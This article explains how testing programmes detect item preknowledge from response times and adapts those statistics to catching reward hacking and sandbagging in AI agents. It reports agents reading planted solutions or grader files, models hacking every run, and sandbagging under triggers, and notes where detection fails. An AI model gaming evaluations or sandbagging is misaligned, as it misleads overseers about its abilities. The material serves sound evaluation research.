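Simulations have to assume how much faster preknowledge makes people, and researchers rarely know who had it in a real exam. Toton and Maynes therefore ran an experiment in which they gave some participants preknowledge. Zopluoglu, Kasli and Toton later analysed the data in *The Effect of Item Preknowledge on Response Time*. The participants were 93 undergraduates taking a 25-item mathematics test from the GRE, the US graduate admissions exam. One group took it without preparation. Two others first had 20 minutes to study 12 of the questions, and one of those two groups also received the correct answers. Everyone had 40 minutes for the test.

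| Group | Correct on the 12 disclosed items | Mean time per disclosed item | Mean time per other item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance material (33 people) | 7.7 | 77 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Questions only (30 people) | 8.6 | 33 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Questions and answers (30 people) | 11.3 | 20 seconds | 124 seconds |

Disclosure made examinees much faster. It increased log speed by about 1.2 for those who saw only the questions and 1.6 for those who also had the answers, after adjusting for small differences on the other items. With 12 compromised items, 13 clean ones and a discrimination of 2, Sinharay's statistic would be about 6 for the first group and 8 for the second, values that hardly any honest examinee would reach.

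People who saw only the questions in advance answered quickly, but they got only about one more disclosed item right than the unprepared group. Presumably they had worked out their own answers beforehand, and some of those were wrong. Response times would identify such people much more easily than scores would.

Toton and Maynes compared each log response time with those of unprepared people who had got the same result, right or wrong, on the same item. They divided the difference by that group's standard deviation and counted values below −1.96. They found 521, compared with the roughly 720 they would have found if prepared people had answered every disclosed item abnormally fast. When they used all the participants as the comparison group instead, they found only 57, because most participants had preknowledge, which made short times look normal. Matching people by result made much less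 difference, since the count against the unprepared group was still 504 without it.

An automatic grouping method then sorted the results into two clusters. It correctly classified 24 of 25 items as disclosed or undisclosed, and 68 of the 70 people with complete data as having preknowledge or not. These rates are probably better than a real programme could expect, because nearly two-thirds of the participants had preknowledge, they had studied the questions minutes earlier, the material was completely accurate, and nobody had a reason to hide what they knew.

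The later analysis, *The Effect of Item Preknowledge on Response Time*, fits a gated model to two data sets, including this one, and also concludes that the effect on speed varies widely and depends on the setting. On a test of this length, a difference of 1.2 makes cheating obvious, but a difference of 0.4 would often go unnoticed. A detection rate from one exam or simulation is therefore a poor guide to another unless preknowledge saves a similar amount of time in both.

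### Telling preknowledge from rapid guessing

People also answer very quickly when they guess because they have run out of time or do not care about the result. Researchers call this rapid guessing.

The answers usually distinguish rapid guessing from preknowledge. Wise and Kuhfeld point out in the Margolis and Feinberg volume that rapid guesses are mostly wrong, while answers based on preknowledge are mostly right. Someone who guesses on ten difficult four-option questions, spending a few seconds on each, would get two or three right on average, and eight or more only about once in 2,400 cases. Eight quick correct answers would therefore effectively rule out guessing, though the person might still be exceptionally good at the subject. *Testing for Aberrant Behavior in Response Time Modeling* gives a quick correct answer to a difficult question as its example of possible preknowledge, since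 many honest people answer easy questions quickly.

*Bayesian Analysis of Aberrant Response and Response Time Data* (Zhang, Zhang and Lu, 2022) uses a model to make this judgement for each answer. Normal answers follow the usual models of ability and speed. For guesses, the chance of success is fixed for each item, whatever the examinee's ability, and the response time comes from one distribution shared by all items. So a guesser may spend the same few seconds on a long question as on a short one.

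For example, suppose a person guesses on 10% of items, and a particular response time is 20 times as likely under guessing as under normal work. Suppose also that guesses are right 25% of the time and normal work is right 50% of the time. If the answer was wrong, the probability that it was a guess is 77%. If it was right, the probability is 53%. One answer leaves considerable uncertainty, but the evidence accumulates over several answers. The model has no category for preknowledge, so it would have to classify a leaked answer as either normal work or a guess.

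Response time can also help distinguish rapid guessing from prior knowledge of the questions. One common rule counts an answer as a rapid guess if it took less than 10% of the item's average time, with the threshold capped at ten seconds. For an item that normally takes 77 seconds, the threshold would be 7.7 seconds. In Toton and Maynes's experiment, people who had the answers still spent an average of 20 seconds on each disclosed item, perhaps because they had to recognise the question and find the right option. A typical answer from this group would therefore not count as a rapid guess, though some would.

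Accuracy is a less reliable sign of preknowledge when the answers examinees studied contain mistakes. People who memorise leaked questions often write their own answer keys and get some answers wrong, so an examinee who relies on such a key can answer quickly but incorrectly. An investigator who finds the key can compare its mistakes with the examinee's wrong answers. Several matches would be strong evidence that the examinee used the key, because an honest person has little reason to make the same errors.

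### Looking for leaked items

A programme can also look for leaked questions instead of the people who saw them. This suits adaptive tests, which draw on the same pool of questions for months, so early examinees can pass questions on to later ones. After a question leaks, more people will get it right, and they will answer it faster.

A testing programme can track a moving average of each item's recent results and raise an alarm when the average drifts too far from its earlier level. Early versions tracked only the proportion of correct answers. Choe, Zhang and Chang (2018), cited in *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, developed a version that also uses response times.

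Response times can reveal a leak sooner than answers can if preknowledge saves examinees enough time. Suppose honest examinees answer an item correctly half the time, as is typical in an adaptive test, and 10% of the latest 200 examinees have seen it. If those who have seen it always answer correctly, the proportion of correct answers rises from 50% to 55%, a rise of 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. If they also take about a quarter of the usual time, the average log time falls by 0.13, or roughly 3.2 standard errors when log times have a standard deviation of 0.57. If they take two-thirds of the usual time instead, the fall is only about 1 standard error, and the answers are the better signal.

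*Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* presents a method that detects leaked items and estimates when they leaked. In simulations with different leakage rates, it detected leaks well and kept false alarms under control. Detection took longer when a leak spread slowly, but a slow leak also distorts fewer scores in the meantime. The programme can use the estimated date to identify which examinees took the test before the item became suspect and which ones it might ask to retake it.

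Wrongly flagging an item does less harm than wrongly accusing a person, because the programme can withdraw the question or stop counting it without deciding whether anybody cheated. Lee and Wollack therefore suppose that programmes require much less evidence to flag an item than to flag a person. An item that fails the check can then go on the list that Sinharay's statistic requires. But if the programme used the same people's response times both to build the list and to accuse examinees, the second finding would be less independent than it looked.

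### What a programme does with a flag

The usual rule in testing is that a programme needs other evidence to support a statistical flag before it penalises anyone. Van der Linden and Guo concluded that unusual response times could not prove that preknowledge was the cause, and they examined the answers for further evidence. Lee and Wollack recommend investigating each flagged examinee individually and combining statistics with observation, because hurrying and low motivation can also produce abnormal results.

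The additional evidence can come from proctors' reports, the computer's log of the session, or a leaked answer key. Van der Linden recommends analysing the times and the answers separately and checking whether the results agree. Agreement is more convincing when the methods have different weaknesses. For instance, rushing near the end of the test could explain a person's short times but would not normally improve their score on the compromised items.

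If they find no other evidence, some testing organisations suspend the decision and invite the examinee to retake the test under controlled conditions with new questions. An honest examinee then has a chance to repeat the result, and someone who relied on the leaked questions will probably do worse.

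## What to measure as an agent's time

An exam clock records how long a person spends reading, thinking and answering. For an agent, an evaluator has to choose between elapsed time, tokens, steps, tool calls and money, and these measures can rank the same runs differently by effort. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer. With its reasoning setting on low, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 1,598 output tokens, 56 model calls and 492 seconds per task. On medium, it averaged 4,125 output tokens but only 33 calls and 268 seconds. It took longer on low because it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

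### Elapsed time

Elapsed (wall-clock) time includes the model's computation, queues at the model provider, network delays and the time tools take to run. Aggarwal and colleagues split it into environment time, which covers carrying out actions and returning screenshots, and agent time, which is the rest. Standard software for desktop agents takes 2 to 3 seconds per action, and 2 of those seconds are a fixed pause that lets the screen update, regardless of how hard the task is.

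The time a task takes also depends on the harness, the software between the model and its tools. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting averaged 74 seconds per task through a simple harness and 145 seconds through OpenAI's Codex. An evaluator can subtract environment time, but agent time still depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is.

Elapsed time is also hard to interpret when work runs in parallel. *SWE-Proof* (2026), an evaluation of agents on software bugs, ran many attempts at once and reported steps and tokens because elapsed time could not be assigned to a single attempt. *FilingLoop* (2026), which tested agents on corporate filings, instead added up the duration of each task and kept that total separate from the length of the experiment. Neither approach fully accounts for subagents, extra copies of a model that an agent starts to handle parts of a task.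 An agent that splits its work among three subagents might finish in a third of the time without doing less work.

An agent can also lengthen a run with almost no effort by telling the computer to wait. Agents already do this for ordinary reasons. After Aggarwal and colleagues removed the fixed pauses, 5.1 seconds of environment time remained per task, and waits that GPT-6 Astra requested made up 4.7 of them.

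### Tokens

Token counts do not depend directly on server speed, but most of the total is text the model rereads, because the harness typically sends it the whole conversation so far at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the input. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times across five software tasks and found that the model wrote only 2.7% of the tokens it processed.

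The number of tokens a model generates is a better measure of effort. It includes reasoning, messages, commands and code, so it will be high for a task that needs a long but simple program. The server can also affect it. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) notes that a provider's batching, load balancing and numerical rounding can make identical requests produce different outputs, even with the model's randomness set to zero.

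*Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning tokens, which exclude commands and code, as the agent's counterpart to the time a person spends working out what to do. Six experienced programmers and an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted the same 84 tasks in text-based programs, using only a keyboard. The agent generally used more reasoning tokens on tasks that took people longer (rank correlation 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.75). The correlation between human and agent key presses was higher, at 0.77. The human times included typing as well as thinking, so the 0.62 is only a rough test of whether reasoning tokens correspond to thinking time. LaRT, a response-time model for language models, similarly uses the length of the chain of thought in place of time.

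Some providers do not report reasoning tokens separately. Anthropic's interface includes them in the output total, so Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, counted the characters in the recorded reasoning instead. Raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum increased the average cost of Smékal's runs from about 12 cents to 56 cents. An agent can also pad its reasoning as much as its limits allow.

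Reasoning tokens are still probably the closest match to an examinee's thinking time, because they depend mainly on the model, its settings and the task. If a provider doesn't report them, generated tokens are the practical substitute. An evaluator should record both, since a shortcut may reduce how much an agent writes more than how much it reasons. For example, an agent that copies the grader's answers avoids writing the program that would have computed them.

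Elapsed time is usually a poor measure of an agent's time because so much of it comes from servers and tools. Elapsed time is more useful when the evaluator runs the model on fixed hardware, one task at a time, and subtracts the time spent on tools.

### Steps and tool calls

One step can include several tool calls. Slow servers do not change the number of steps or tool calls, but the way the agent groups its actions does. For example, an agent can click on a field, type a word and press Enter in one step or three.

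In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cleaned up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet five times and got full marks each time. One run took seven steps and 97 seconds because the agent entered formulas separately for successive rows. Another took two steps and 40 seconds because the agent filled every row at once. The 40-second run was much quicker only because the agent had found a better legitimate method.

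Steps can also fall while total effort rises. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested agents on code that researchers had rewritten without changing what it did. On one benchmark, Claude Opus took 19.8% fewer steps than on the original code but wrote about twice as many tokens per step, and its total cost rose by 4%. Smékal found a correlation of 0.95 between the logarithms of step count and cost across solved runs. That figure pools different tasks and reasoning settings, so steps may track cost less closely when one agent repeats one task.

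Failed connections and automatic retries can add tool calls unrelated to the agent's method. The agent can also lower its tool-call count by combining several commands into one script, or raise it by running trivial commands. In Thaman's log-file task, an honest agent that wrote a single script could have made nearly as few calls as the hacked run, which made two.

### Money

The cost of a run is its token counts multiplied by their prices, so it has the same weaknesses as the counts, plus some from billing. Providers charge much less for cached text, which they have recently processed and stored. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of matching classical texts to their translations, put its agent's usage at $2.03 with caching and about $8.30 without. Cached text expires, sometimes after five minutes, so a slow tool could make a run more expensive even if the agent does no extra work.

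Prices also change, but an evaluator can compare old and new runs at the same prices by calculating costs from logged usage and a saved price list, as *FilingLoop* did. Even then, a single total combines very different activities. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that rereading cached text was the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though each output token was roughly 80 times as expensive as a cached one. In Smékal's runs, output accounted for about half the cost. A shortcut that halved the output would therefore reduce the bill by different proportions for the two models. Token counts are better than money for detecting cheating, though money is more useful for budgeting.

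### How much repeated runs vary

An evaluator can have the same agent attempt the same task many times from a fresh start, which testing programmes cannot do with people because people remember the questions. The more the agent's time varies between runs, the larger a time saving must be for an evaluator to notice it.

Smékal ran each combination of task, prompt and reasoning setting 15 times. Costs typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so about two-thirds of runs fell between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical cost. More expensive settings varied more in dollars but by similar proportions, which supports using a log scale, as the lognormal model does.

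Two larger studies found a similar spread. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Trivedi and Schmitt ran Claude Code ten times on each version of 33 tasks, and the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one with the fewest. If log costs were normally distributed with Smékal's spread, the expected ratio of highest to lowest would be about 1.8 for four runs and 2.5 for ten.

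With that spread, the standard deviation of the log cost is 0.29, equivalent to a discrimination of 3.4 in the lognormal model. If an evaluator knew the typical cost exactly and flagged any residual below −1.96, the check would flag only runs that cost less than 56% of the typical amount. It would catch about 66% of hacks that halved the cost, but only 28% of those that cut it by a third. Comparing groups of runs can reveal smaller savings. If an agent hacked in every one of ten runs, comparing their average with that of ten honest runs could reveal a saving of about 23%.

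Some tasks vary far more than this. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task differed by a factor of up to 30, which would be practically impossible under the lognormal model with a standard deviation of 0.29. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks, ten runs on the same code used between 1.4 and 10.6 million input tokens. A cut-off based on the typical spread could flag many honest runs on such tasks.

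The spread also depends on the model, so an evaluator has to estimate it separately for each one. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Llama averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench tasks and Claude averaged 53, but Llama's step counts varied more relative to their average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) summarize the spread in a single score. They divide the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, average the results across resources such as cost, time and calls, and convert that average to a score between 0 and 1. Smékal's spread would score about 0.74. Keeping the resources separate is better for detecting cheating, since a hack may save only one of them.

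Smékal also tested a prompt that supplied the finished fix and told the agent to apply it. These runs cost 5% to 19% as much as runs with a full description of the problem. With a standard deviation of 0.29, their residuals would be below −5, so the check would flag nearly all of them. This setup is close to item preknowledge, but it probably exaggerates the savings from most hacks, because the agent did not have to search for the answer or check it.

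### What can replace time intensity

For an agent, the simplest substitute for an item's time intensity is the median resource use in earlier honest runs of the same task. The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few runs with very high use.

Even one earlier run of a task makes its cost much easier to predict. When Smékal predicted a task's cost from the costs of four other tasks, the typical error was 161%. Adding a single cheap run of the new task reduced the error to 36%, and ten runs reduced it to 25%. These predictions covered prompts and reasoning settings that the earlier runs had not used, so predicting another run under identical conditions should be easier. Based on the spread alone, a new run would be flagged if it cost less than 44% of a single earlier run, or less than 55% of the geometric mean of ten.

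The earlier runs need to match the new one closely. In Smékal's study, replacing the full description with a short user story raised costs by about 30% on average and by 115% on one task. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that adding a file of agent instructions to a software project cut average output tokens and elapsed time by about 20% each. Models also differ in efficiency, so one model's runs are a poor baseline for another's.

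The baseline should include only runs that passed, because failed attempts are often long. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an earlier study in which unresolved attempts used about four times the resources of successful ones. The baseline must also exclude runs in which the agent hacked. In Toton and Maynes's exam experiment, including people with advance knowledge of the questions in the comparison group hid most of the abnormally short times. An evaluator may have no suitable runs for a task like the RE-Bench one where o3 eventually hacked every time.

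The time that skilled people need is another possible baseline, and it doesn't require any honest agent runs. But it predicts agents' resource use only loosely. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each SWE-bench Verified bug would take to fix, and found a rank correlation of 0.32 (Kendall's tau). On about 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they averaged on tasks expected to take over an hour. Hu and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.62, but they used Spearman's measure, which usually gives higher values than Kendall's. They also measured people's actual times instead of relying on estimates in broad categories.

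### Estimating human time with BRIDGE

Measuring human times is expensive, and many benchmarks have none. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate them from the tasks that models pass and fail. They use a response model like those for exams, in which the log odds that model j passes task i are:

log odds of passing = aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

The letters mean the same as in the exam model, with AI models as the examinees and tasks as the items. Liu and colleagues fitted this to results from several benchmarks, then used METR's 170 tasks with known human times to relate difficulty to time:

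ln(human time) = slope × bᵢ + intercept

This line explained 81% of the variation in log human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26, so a task three units harder would take a person about 11.5 times as long. The relationship is much stronger than those between difficulty and time intensity in the exams described earlier. One likely reason is that METR's tasks range from single computer operations to AI research problems, while exam items are more alike.

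Liu and colleagues then tested the line on other benchmarks. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time people had taken, but this figure excludes puzzles that no model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates matched experts' time categories better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did.

BRIDGE predicts human time, which an evaluator would still have to convert into tokens. The weak correlation that Bai and colleagues found suggests that this conversion would add a large error. Even a twofold error in the baseline could hide a hack that halved token use. Undetected hacks could also bias BRIDGE's predictions. If several models passed a task by cheating, BRIDGE would rate the task as easier and predict a shorter human time, which would make a pass that used suspiciously few tokens look more normal. These estimates are therefore better suited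 to a rough first screening than to judging individual runs.

### What to log

An evaluator cannot reconstruct most of these measures from a final score and a total bill. To compare runs later, the log needs the following fields.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider, hardware if known, harness version and reasoning setting | Each can change how much an honest run uses |
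| Exact prompt, task version, random seed and limits on time or steps | Baseline runs need the same conditions |
| Start and end of every model call and tool call, including waits the agent requested | These separate agent time from environment time |
| New input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens for each call | These allow the evaluator to recalculate costs at fixed prices |
| Reasoning text, if the provider supplies it | Its length can replace a missing reasoning-token count |
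| Every command and its result, with errors and retries marked | Infrastructure faults can inflate the counts |
| Subagents' logs, linked to the main run | Their work would otherwise be missing from the total |
| A dated price list | Prices change between runs |
| The grader's decision, why the run ended, and any reviewer's verdict on hacking | The baseline should include only honest passes |

The reason a run ended is easy to overlook. Smékal first stopped every run after 60 steps, which cut off more of the runs with sparse prompts because those runs took longer. When he repeated the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120 steps, 108 finished. If he had dropped them instead, the baseline would have lost many of its longest successful runs. In a check for cheating, that loss would make honest work look quicker than it is, so a hacked run would stand out less.

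## Fitting response-time models to language models and agents

An evaluator who has logged the tokens for every run could, in principle, fit the response-time models that testing programmes use. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work that applies a response-time test for cheating to agents. The closest work is the Latency-Response Theory model (LaRT), which replaces response time with the length of a language model's chain of thought. Its creators built it to rank models, not to catch cheating. Other researchers have used exam statistics to find odd patterns in language models' answers, but without using time. A test for agents could borrow from both, though several assumptions reasonable for exams look doubtful for agents.

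### The LaRT equations

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted van der Linden's hierarchical framework to language models. For language model i and question j, LaRT has three parts:

P(correct answer) = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)

ln Tᵢⱼ ~ N(ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ, λⱼ)

(θᵢ, τᵢ) ~ N(0, Σ), where both variances in Σ are 1 and the correlation is ρ

Here Tᵢⱼ is the number of tokens the model writes before its final answer. The parameter ωⱼ corresponds to time intensity, and the speed τᵢ is high for models that write little. The parameter φⱼ lets the effect of speed vary between questions, as in Fox and colleagues' version of the exam model. The variance of the log length is λⱼ, so √λⱼ corresponds to 1/αⱼ in the exam model. Ability θᵢ and discrimination aⱼ have their usual meanings, but a higher bⱼ makes a question easier, not harder.

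Xu and colleagues estimate the question parameters first. Their program draws a plausible ability and speed for each language model, adjusts the question parameters to fit, and repeats this many times, giving each new round less weight. It then holds the question parameters fixed and finds the most probable ability and speed for each model.

### What LaRT showed on mathematics questions

Xu and colleagues gave more than 80 open models four sets of competition mathematics questions: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). They capped each response at 10,240 tokens. They used two prompts, one with a worked example and one without, and counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate test-taker. After they dropped those that got nothing right, 138 remained.

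On all four sets, ability and speed were strongly negatively correlated, meaning that better models reasoned for longer. The correlation was stronger on harder sets. In the exams described earlier, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.30. Part of the difference may come from the sample, which runs from Llama 2 to recent models trained to reason at length. The correlation might be weaker among models that all had such training.

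Because of this correlation, length helps estimate ability. If ρ were −0.8, the value that Xu and colleagues used in simulations, speed would explain 64% of the variation in ability, far more than in the exams. To test the benefit, they combined the three smaller sets into one set of 100 questions. They fitted the question parameters on 100 test-takers, estimated the ability of the other 28 from four-fifths of the questions, and predicted their answers to the rest. The mean absolute error was 0.183 with LaRT and 0.269 with a model that ignored length. LaRT did better in all five rounds, but its advantage ranged from 0.013 to 0.156.

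Using response length also changes how LaRT ranks models. On AIME25, it ranked an "instruct" version of Qwen3-30B above a "thinking" version, although the instruct version got 14 questions right with an average of 5,922 tokens and the thinking version got 15 right with 5,168. A model that had memorised the answers and wrote very little might therefore get a lower ability estimate than its score suggests, but LaRT has no parameter for whether a model has seen a question before.

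An evaluator could still use LaRT's predictions to calculate residuals, although Xu and colleagues did not use LaRT this way. Suppose a question has ωⱼ = 8, φⱼ = 0.5 and λⱼ = 0.36, and a model has a speed of 1. The expected log length is 7.5, or about 1,800 tokens. If the model answers correctly in 600 tokens, the residual is (6.4 − 7.5)/0.6, or about −1.8. An honest response would be that short about once in 30 questions.

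### Odd patterns of right and wrong answers

Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a set of answers is for someone of a given ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied one to safety benchmarks, where an item is usually a harmful request and a safe response counts as correct. They fitted a response model to 192 language models on eight benchmarks. (Another study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), used similar models to shorten safety tests.)

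Their statistic, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the responses:

l = Σ[xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Here xⱼ is 1 for a safe response and 0 otherwise, and Pⱼ is the fitted probability of a safe response. If Pⱼ is 0.95, a safe response adds −0.05 to l and an unsafe one adds −3.0. A model that fails several easy items and passes hard ones will get a strongly negative l_z, even if its total score is ordinary.

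Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on sandbagging, defined here as behaving more cautiously than usual during an evaluation. They instructed models to sandbag on every request, only in their weakest category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the cut-off to flag 10% of 171 models without those instructions.

| When the model was more cautious | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
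| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every request | 35% |

Each rate comes from only about 30 runs. A model that changes its behaviour on every item looks like an ordinary model with a different ability, which explains both the low rate for uniform caution and the blind spot in response-time residuals. Comparing such a model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate detected the change in 84% of cases.

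For agents, the equivalent warning sign would be passing hard tasks while failing easier ones. Some hacking agents might show this pattern, since most of the models in Thaman's benchmark hacked more on the hard versions of tasks. But an agent that hacked successfully on every task would look very capable, and an honest agent with uneven skills could also pass hard tasks and fail easier ones.

Evaluators should calibrate these statistics on real models rather than rely on the standard normal distribution. To flag 10% of normal models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed a cut-off of −0.87, not the −1.28 that distribution would give. In their online summary, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they caution that future models will need their own calibration and that models trained to sandbag would probably be harder to catch than models told to do it.

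### A test comparing exposed and fresh tasks

Sinharay's statistic compares an examinee's speed on leaked and clean items. The test below is a construction that applies the same idea to agents, and its numbers are calculations, not experimental results. The evaluator needs some exposed tasks, whose solution or grader the agent could have found, and some fresh ones with no known exposure. For each task, the evaluator also needs mⱼ, the expected log token use for an honest pass. The residual, in log units, is:

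rⱼ = ln(tokens used on task j) − mⱼ

The test then compares the average residuals of the two groups:

z = (mean r on fresh tasks − mean r on exposed tasks) / (s√(1/n_exposed + 1/n_fresh))

Here s is the standard deviation of the residuals. An agent that is equally efficient on both groups will have a z near zero, whether it uses many or few tokens overall. A large positive z means it used unexpectedly few tokens on exposed tasks.

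Suppose s is 0.6 and hacking cuts token use by 40%, which lowers the log token count by 0.51. A single hacked run would then be only 0.51/0.6 standard deviations below the expected value, a z of about −0.9. About one honest run in five would use that few tokens. To be three standard deviations below, a run would have to use about a sixth of the expected tokens.

Averaging over tasks makes the same saving much easier to detect. With 20 exposed and 20 fresh tasks, the standard error is 0.19 and the expected z is about 2.7. A cut-off that flags 1% of honest agents would catch about 64% of agents with that average saving. The table gives the expected z for other numbers of tasks and for a smaller spread.

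| Tasks in each group | Spread of 0.6 | Spread of 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 3.8 | 7.9 |

The smaller spread comes from Smékal's repeated runs and covers only chance differences in cost when one agent repeats one task. The larger one is an assumption that also allows for errors in mⱼ, which may arise because an agent is unusually good or bad at a particular task or because the expected value comes from other agents. If chance differences have a standard deviation of 0.29 and the total is 0.6, these errors have a standard deviation of 0.53, or a factor of about 1.7. A test based on reasoning alone might need an even larger spread, since Trivedi and Schmitt found that reasoning length varied more between runs than input tokens did. Using one spread for every task is also a simplification, since Bai and colleagues found more variation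 between runs on expensive problems. LaRT instead gives each question its own variance.

Averaging does not remove an error shared by a whole group of tasks. If the expected token use were 20% too low on all the fresh tasks, z would rise by about 1.2 without any hacking. Such an error could easily occur if the exposed tasks came from an old public benchmark and the evaluator had just written the fresh ones.

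The leaked and fresh tasks also need to differ enough that exposure to the leaked ones has little effect on how the model handles the fresh ones. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained on leaked questions also became more confident on similar questions they had not seen. If this training also shortened their reasoning on the fresh tasks, the gap between the two groups would shrink. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) uses a related comparison to detect leaked benchmarks, but it compares accuracy when the model has to answer without reasoning.

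### Using the same task with and without the exposure

A better design would run each task twice, once with the solution accessible and once without, so that the agent's particular strengths on that task largely cancel out. If the chance spread is 0.29, 20 such pairs would give an expected z of 5.6 for a 40% saving, compared with 2.7 for the unpaired design with the same 40 runs.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) already provides the materials for this. It takes 89 command-line tasks and adds a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests. File watchers record any access to these files, so an evaluator can identify these hacks without a human or model judging the run. The watchers miss any other kind of hack. Running the same agents on the original tasks would supply the other half of each pair.

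Roth and colleagues' results suggest the saving might be hard to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the planted files in 34.5% of tasks when it wasn't warned against doing so. If it saved 40% on those tasks and nothing on the rest, the expected z for 20 pairs would fall from 5.6 to about 1.7. Using all 89 tasks would raise it to about 3.5.

The agents also kept working after they hacked. Among 160 runs, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. In one case, Kimi K3 found the reference solution to a programming task and planned to run it for comparison while working out the details itself. Using a solution this way may reduce an agent's resource use only slightly, or increase it. Roth and colleagues analysed when agents hacked and how this varied with difficulty, but not whether the hacked runs used fewer resources.

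Simpler comparisons are misleading because the agents hacked more often on harder tasks, which Roth and colleagues defined as those that took models longer. A hack that cuts a 60,000-token task to 36,000 tokens still uses more tokens than an honest pass on a 20,000-token task, so pooling all the runs could make hacking appear to increase token use. Some existing data can't be used to solve this problem. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines several reward-hacking datasets, notes that the hacked and honest runs in one of them cannot be matched by prompt.

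### Repeated runs and mixed strategies

Running the agent ten times on each task is much less informative than running it once on ten times as many tasks. Runs on the same task share whatever is unusual about that agent on that task, so averaging them removes only the chance variation between runs. With 20 exposed and 20 fresh tasks, ten runs of each would raise the expected z from 2.7 to about 3.0.

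An evaluator who treated all 400 runs as independent would calculate a z of about 8.5 instead. This mistake would also cause more false alarms, since a cut-off of 3 would flag about one honest agent in seven rather than the expected one in 740. It is safer to average the runs within each task, then use the number of tasks as the sample size.

The lognormal model also assumes that honest token use clusters around one typical value, but an agent may have two legitimate methods. GPT-6 Astra, for example, filled a spreadsheet in either two steps or seven. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two methods, one of which takes three times as many tokens as the other. Even if each method has a chance spread of only 0.29, the overall spread would be 0.62. Honest runs using the shorter method would typically use 42% fewer tokens than the geometric mean, about the same saving as the hack in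 the example.

Fitting a separate distribution to each method could help, but the evaluator would need enough honest runs to identify them. A new model might also find a third method that none of those runs used.

### Few models, many of them related

Exam models usually rely on data from hundreds or thousands of people. When Xu and colleagues fitted LaRT to only 50 test-takers, its estimates of difficulty and discrimination were far from its estimates with the full set. With 100 test-takers, they were much closer. Difficulty is also hard to estimate when nearly every model fails a question, because the data then put almost no upper limit on it.

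Even a fairly large sample can give unstable estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models in half and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. Adding prior assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised this to 68%.

Expected token use is simpler to estimate because it is an average. With five independent agents and a spread of 0.6, its standard error would be about 0.27, or a factor of 1.3. But agents are often not independent, because they may share a developer, training data or a harness. If the residuals of 20 agents on a task had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average would be only as precise as one from three independent agents.

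LaRT's basic version assumes that test-takers are independent, but its sample included many models from the Qwen and Llama families, as well as the same models under two prompts. Xu and colleagues suggest letting models from one family share a starting distribution. An evaluator testing for cheating could also check whether an agent still stands out against a baseline of only models from its family, and against one that excludes them.

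### Capped lengths

When a response reaches a token limit, its recorded length is only a minimum. LaRT's formula treats that length as complete. The error is small if few responses reach the limit, but it can matter on hard questions.

Suppose honest responses to a question have a median of 8,000 tokens and a spread of 0.6. About a third of them would exceed LaRT's limit of 10,240. Recording each of those as 10,240 would lower the estimated typical length to about 7,000 and the estimated spread to 0.43. A cut-off of −1.96 on the residual would then flag about 5% of honest responses instead of 2.5%, because the narrower spread makes short responses look more unusual.

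The analyst can avoid this by using, for those responses, the probability that the length exceeds the limit. Agent evaluations need the same correction for limits on steps or time.

### Baselines that already contain hacks

If some of the baseline runs were hacked, the expected token use will be too low on the tasks where the evaluator is looking for savings. Suppose half of the baseline runs on each exposed task were hacks that saved 40%. In the comparison of 20 exposed and 20 fresh tasks, an agent that hacked every exposed task would have an expected z of 1.3 instead of 2.7. An honest agent's expected z would be −1.3, as if exposure had slowed it down. If every baseline run was hacked, the expected z for another hacking agent would be zero.

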